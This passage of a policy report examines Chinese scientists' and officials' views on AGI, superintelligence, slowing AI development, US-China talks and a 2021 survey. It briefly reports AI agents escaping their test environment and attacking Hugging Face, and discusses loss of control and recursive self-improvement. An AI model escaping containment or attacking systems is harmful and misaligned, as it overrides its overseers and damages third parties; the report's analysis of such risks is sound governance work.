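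The United States, Britain and the European Union differ partly because their legislators asked experts different questions. In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee invited Bengio, Russell and Amodei to discuss principles for regulating AI. Bengio and Russell had signed the call for a six-month pause four months earlier, but neither made a general pause his main recommendation. Bengio wanted national and international regulation, more safety research and defences against rogue AI. Russell proposed a compulsory off-switch for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves, and the recall of systems that broke the rules. Amodei asked for secure supply chains, testing and auditing, and funding for research into measuring AI's abilities.

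The AI company employees who supported Sanders and Casar in 2026 were responding to a bill that already contained a ban. Their statements are good evidence that some people at these companies want a ban, but they don't show how many would have chosen it from a list of alternatives.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee investigating large language models in 2023 asked what needed to happen over the next one to three years. It concluded in February 2024 that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and probably not within ten, and it recommended more attention to nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. This was reasonable for a three-year outlook, but it gave Parliament little help in deciding whether to prepare for irreversible harm that might come later.

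After the EU passed the AI Act, the European Commission asked independent experts to help write the code of practice. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. He had to work out how developers should manage the risks of models that the law allowed them to build, which doesn't imply that he thought they should build them. Three months after the code came out, he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

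## The debate among Chinese experts

The most common objection in Congress to stopping American AI development is that China would carry on. Whether it would depends partly on what Chinese scientists and officials are trying to build, and on how dangerous they think it is. Chinese scientists do discuss the risks, although Thomas Mahnken, the head of a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about them in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that quotes Mahnken, traces the published views of three senior researchers, in one case back to 2015.

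### One term, two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The last two words mean "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Chinese writers use the same phrase for the general-purpose models that the EU's AI Act regulates. When the Communist Party's Politburo called in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, it may have meant machines that could do most human work, or just better chatbots. Translating the phrase as "AGI" assumes the first meaning, perhaps without evidence.

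An author who uses "AGI" to mean human-level AI may not be including superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes sharply between the two in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. Superintelligence, he says, would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often couldn't follow. On these definitions, someone can consistently favour AGI and fear superintelligence.

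jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba, with its announced plan to build superintelligence, is an exception. If the impression is right, most Chinese companies would feel that a ban on superintelligence cost them little, while a halt to AGI would threaten their main line of work. That should make the narrower prohibition easier to negotiate. But a company that doesn't expect superintelligence also has little reason to put up with inspectors whose job is to prevent it.

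### Whether anyone should build it

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine in 2018 against trying to build "strong AI". This is an older term for machines with human-level intelligence, which Zhou took to include a mind of their own. He wrote that mainstream research was not heading towards strong AI and that nobody knew how to get there. Even if it were possible, he argued, serious researchers should not pursue it, because it could threaten human survival.

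Zhou's position amounts to a voluntary ban that each scientist applies to their own work. It was easier to follow in 2018, when ordinary machine learning and the pursuit of strong AI looked like separate activities. Today's frontier models came out of ordinary machine learning, so a researcher could have always obeyed Zhou's rule and still helped build systems that some people now consider close to AGI.

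Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has been more hopeful. In 2015 he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than we are, but admitted nobody could yet tell whether we would meet "angels or devils". He signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause. By the middle of 2025 he still defended that letter but preferred to speed up work on defences, arguing that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

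This is a good approach to dangers such as cyberattacks, where better defences can protect people from an attacker's AI. It is less helpful against loss of control, where the fear is that an AI will turn on its owner. The essay on the three scientists also notes that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research, although he recommends building such defences.

Zeng comes closest to asking for a slowdown. A commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence a few months after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on it. Zeng argued that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic, because the system's abilities would magnify it. He thought developers could deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models.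 But he expected that the main method of teaching human values to AI, in which people rate a model's answers, would fail on a superintelligence. He therefore thought it better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

He did not specify how much slower, who should slow down first or when they could speed up again. He wanted an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development while there are no rules. That duty would fall on both China and the United States. In this report's terms, he supports pacing for superintelligence, but nothing in the interview suggests he wants to hold back AGI.

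Song-Chun Zhu, who left a professorship in California to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, regards the AGI race as partly a contest over narrative. He has long doubted that training larger language models on more data will lead to general intelligence, and favours systems that learn many tasks from little data. If he is right, Americans and Chinese who measure the race in chips and model sizes have accepted a mistaken account of where AGI will come from. A cap on training compute would then restrict models that do not lead to AGI, while research like Zhu's could continue on much smaller machines.

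### Researchers' remedies

In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published an article on the security risks of AGI in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. They traced the risks to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to a "consciousness" that people cannot control. They proposed much the same remedies as Western researchers had: to understand AI systems better, to align and control them, and to standardise how developers design, train and secure them.

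The article is less consistent in its details. In one passage it calls for AGI to develop a human-like consciousness so that it can learn how to learn, but elsewhere it treats consciousness as what lets a machine escape control. It proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only a simulation of the whole brain would work. The article is good evidence that Chinese researchers were thinking about loss of control before ChatGPT existed, but it gave regulators very little to enforce.

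Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, argues that a machine can't become truly intelligent if it must obey completely, so its makers have to allow it some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines rivalled human intelligence. He was thinking mainly of unpredictable neural networks, biased algorithms and deepfakes, and he dismissed the idea that anyone would use AI to make weapons. He wants thorough evaluation before use and supervision throughout research and development. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that governments should restrict such machines. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the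 problem, though he has been making the argument for years.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed the closest thing to a general rule. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, this requires pacing. If safety methods improved by 10 per cent in a year and capabilities were on course to improve by 40 per cent, developers would have to hold back three-quarters of the planned capability gain or speed up the safety work.

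However, nobody has a common unit for the two axes, so a laboratory could choose a safety test on which its models were improving quickly and claim to be on the line. Zhou's plan for reaching safe AGI is also weak because some of the methods it lists, such as reading a model's internal workings, are still research goals. But his laboratory produces some of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities.

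Zhang Hongjiang, who helped found Huang's academy, has suggested a measure that would be much easier to check. In a discussion translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he recalled hearing that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI developers should spend 10 or 15 per cent on safety, since their technology might also lead to human extinction. An auditor could verify that share, though spending more doesn't guarantee that the safety work succeeds.

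### The answer to the American essays

None of these researchers was responding to a rival's proposal. Amodei made one in September 2026, in an essay that proposed slowing development while continuing to restrict chip sales to China, and warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the reply mainly as an answer to the chip restrictions. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

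State media went further. Seven months after publishing Zeng's case for going slowly, China Daily ran an editorial that called Altman and Musk's support for Amodei a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as The Straits Times reports in *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editors compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. They also wanted China and the United States to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

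The Global Times, another state newspaper, took up the theme that week. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse a moratorium share the aim of containing China. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) adds that the companies calling for restraint were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

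Some of this is fair. Western critics have made the same complaint about the releases, and Amodei did tie his slowdown to the American lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as wanting to keep that lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Observers in Beijing may therefore doubt that the American slowdown will ever begin.

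But the charge that safety is only a pretext doesn't explain why OpenAI cancelled a release or why Anthropic held one back for four months. The Chinese reaction also doesn't show how the government would respond to a different offer. Nobody had proposed that both countries slow down equally, with inspections on each side and no new restrictions on chips. A government that rejects Amodei's terms might reject those too, but it hasn't had to decide.

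### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November, and senior Chinese advisers responded two days later at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the event with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported the remarks on 3 December.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed letting "one concern or another" lead to restrictions that would hinder AI. He thought regulators should instead make AI systems trustworthy.

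Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and proposed civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted the law to require developers to report incidents, according to The Free Press Journal.

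The aviation comparison supports stricter control than Gong's remark about market forces suggests. An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, whatever the demand from airlines. The equivalent for AI would be staged development with a public agency in charge. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also borrowed from aircraft inspection, so Gong and Amodei may be closer on product safety than on speed. But aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nobody could learn from a first serious AI accident if it killed everyone.

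Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who moderated the session, was more cautious. He warned that the companies developing the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun but does not favour slowing development in response.

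### What Gao would restrict

Gao did accept one kind of restriction, on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals without human involvement. How much it would cover depends on what "design limits" means.

Suppose a company trains a model to help office workers and later finds that it can also break into computers. If a design limit means the abilities that the makers intended, the model has exceeded it. Gao's rule could then cover most frontier models, because training often produces abilities that developers neither programmed nor expected. If a design limit instead means the actions that the makers permit, the model breaks the rule only when it acts without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

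On the second reading, a regulator would need to predict misconduct, since Gao speaks of systems that *could* exceed their limits. Xue's warning is a serious problem for this reading. If even the developers can't tell in advance when a model will cross a line, a rule that applies only to models known to be capable of crossing it may take effect too late. The usual answer is to stop for tests well before the expected danger, but that means slowing down for a while because of a concern, which is roughly what Gao objects to.

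The part of Gao's rule about goals might cover recursive self-improvement, because an AI that designed and trained its successor without supervision would also choose the successor's goals. Gao could reply that the successor is a new system rather than the old one rewriting itself, but the effect on human control would be much the same. If his rule covers this case, he and Amodei agree that somebody should restrict the most dangerous form of AI research. They still disagree about whether to slow the work leading up to it.

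Gao's restriction on systems that revise their own values would also apply to the superintelligence Zeng hopes for, which would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Zeng hopes for this because he doubts that rules imposed from outside would hold. His approach is riskier than Gao's, since a machine free to work out its own morality might arrive at one that we would hate. But if Zeng is right that imposed rules will fail on a superintelligence, Gao's restriction wouldn't make one safe either, and the remaining option would be not to build it.

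### Official warnings

Chinese officials also say people could lose control of AI. Premier Li Qiang told an international business conference in June 2026 that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent and that slow governance could have serious consequences, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He was asking for faster regulation rather than slower development.

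On 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry condemned fearmongering, Chinese regulators released an updated AI safety governance framework. An official standards body had written it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The framework describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI, the same development that worried Amodei, and calls for careful watch over whether the technology's speed and direction might outrun human foresight and control. The rejection of Amodei's essay was therefore not a denial of the danger it described. But watching a process is a much weaker commitment than limiting it, and the passage does not require Chinese laboratories to stop their work.

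Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a stronger warning. Its author wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take the original phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself out of control. The article didn't call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

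Chinese companies are pursuing the process that these documents describe. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that they were trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. By November the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These stated goals may be partly advertising, but they suggest that official warnings have not made self-improvement a forbidden subject in Chinese laboratories.

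Beijing's larger aim is to help set the rules for AI. At a Shanghai conference in July, President Xi Jinping said that no single nation should dominate AI, called for a global effort to govern it, and objected to what he called the overstretching of national security, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, in which specialists discuss the speech, introduces the conference as a chance for Beijing to offer the world an alternative model of AI development. Xi has also urged the United Nations to lead AI regulation. At home, China has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but no comprehensive AI law, though the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

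### Joint statements by scientists

Some Chinese scientists have joined Western colleagues in endorsing firmer limits than Gao's. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have brought together researchers such as Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. At the first meeting they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, more than twice the top of Zhang Hongjiang's range.

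In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by building new systems of equal or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Others would bar systems from seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their developers. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai focused on preparing for AI emergencies and finding ways to verify that developers respect such limits.

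The Beijing red line is broader than Gao's rule because it covers a machine that keeps its original goals but makes itself far more capable. It still allows fast development, since a company could approve one AI-designed improvement after another. It would slow development only if the people giving approval had to understand what they were approving.

The statements show that experts from both countries can agree on a text about loss of control, which removes a common argument against trying. However, they do not bind any laboratory or government, and the participants already took the danger seriously enough to attend. China now has its own body for such contacts, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, consider its emergence a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier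 AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home and tension abroad.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Axios reported that the Americans called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement, as The Express Tribune carried it, called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name commits Beijing to much less, since the two sides could discuss deepfakes and chip sales under it for years without discussing superintelligence.

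The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted people to keep a role in military decisions. The Chinese government published only a brief account of the talks, and jacquesthibs notes that this account adds little. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and by early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear.

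Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the mechanism would need a shared definition of an AI accident and a list of the incidents that each side must report. Without these, one government might class an event like the break-in at Hugging Face as an AI accident, while the other treated it as an ordinary crime or a private matter for the company. If an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, a quick message could also keep the victim from mistaking it for a deliberate attack by a state.

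A working channel would not restrict anyone's research. It would resemble an early step in MIRI's treaty plan, in which the two countries set up secure communications long before they negotiate limits. Each side would also learn how promptly and honestly the other reports its failures, which would be useful before agreeing to anything larger.

### How far public views reflect private ones

Chinese experts can't speak as freely as American ones. According to the essay on Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, prudent people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom, so what they say gives some indication of what they think. Some may also talk about safety to join an international class of far-sighted scientists.

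The suspicion that Chinese warnings exist to persuade foreigners to slow down seems mistaken. Many of the statements in the essay come from speeches to Chinese audiences or from Chinese websites, and nobody promoted them in English. Their main effect has been on Chinese opinion. This argument is weaker for statements made abroad, such as Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes that warning in a collection of similar ones. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, so its collection is useful for finding cautious voices but can't show how common they are. The Global Times has the opposite bias when it chooses analysts to interview.

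Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, when no official had condemned the idea, whereas Gao and Gong spoke eleven weeks after the Foreign Ministry and state newspapers had attacked the American proposals. By then a government adviser would have found it awkward to agree with Amodei in public, so their rejection is better evidence of the official position than of what either man believes. They may well believe it, since Gao has a national laboratory to run and many Americans share Gong's argument about vested interests. Xue's doubt about developers' foresight is slightly better evidence of his own view, because he had no obvious need to raise it.

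### An anonymous survey

A survey by Zeng and his colleague Sun Kang is valuable despite its age because the respondents were anonymous and so had less reason to follow the official line. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports 1,032 valid responses collected in China between May and July 2021. It defines AGI as AI that can do everything humans can, superintelligence as AI that surpasses us in every respect, and strong AI as the two together.

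About 29 per cent of the respondents worked in AI, half of them as scholars and half in technology development. Another 27 per cent came from other natural sciences, 5 per cent from the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies. The table compares these 63 with the whole sample.

| Question | All respondents answering yes | Those with honours answering yes |
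|---|---|---|
| Should people develop strong AI? | 77% | 79% |
| Does strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% | 72% |
| Can strong AI coexist harmoniously with humans? | About 69% | 69% |
| Are humans willing to coexist harmoniously with it? | About 69% | 76% |

If the percentages in the first two rows refer to everyone surveyed, at least 45 per cent of respondents must have thought both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it. Many of them mentioned higher productivity and an easier life as benefits, and loss of control was the risk they raised most often. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least enthusiastic, though 64 per cent of them (35 of 55) still favoured development.

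That combination is close to what Chinese advisers and officials say openly in 2026, so the public and private positions may not differ much. It doesn't show that the respondents were reckless. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI posed a risk, not how large the risk was, so someone who put it at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 60. They also didn't ask whether development should wait until strong AI was safe. When the Future of Life Institute offered Americans that option in 2025, 64 per cent chose it, and many Chinese respondents might have too.

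Most respondents doubted that strong AI would arrive within ten years, and 2050 was the most popular date. Of those with honours, about 5 per cent thought that autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, while 21 per cent expected it to get no further than the level of a fruit fly. Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign researchers do. They base this on the fact that about 89 per cent of their sample gave some date, while 90 per cent of AI scholars in a foreign survey expected it by around 2109. The comparison is weak because one of the Chinese options was "after 2120", which sets no upper limit.

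The sample can't represent Chinese experts, let alone the Chinese public. The researchers posted the questionnaire openly and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, including with their own circles of friends, and participants could skip any question. People already interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part. Participants also answered more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when an existential risk from AI could still seem generations away.

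The survey's most important limitation for the argument about a moratorium is its definition of strong AI. Respondents had to give a single answer about AGI and superintelligence, even if they wanted AGI as a tool but feared superintelligence, as Zeng himself does in 2026.
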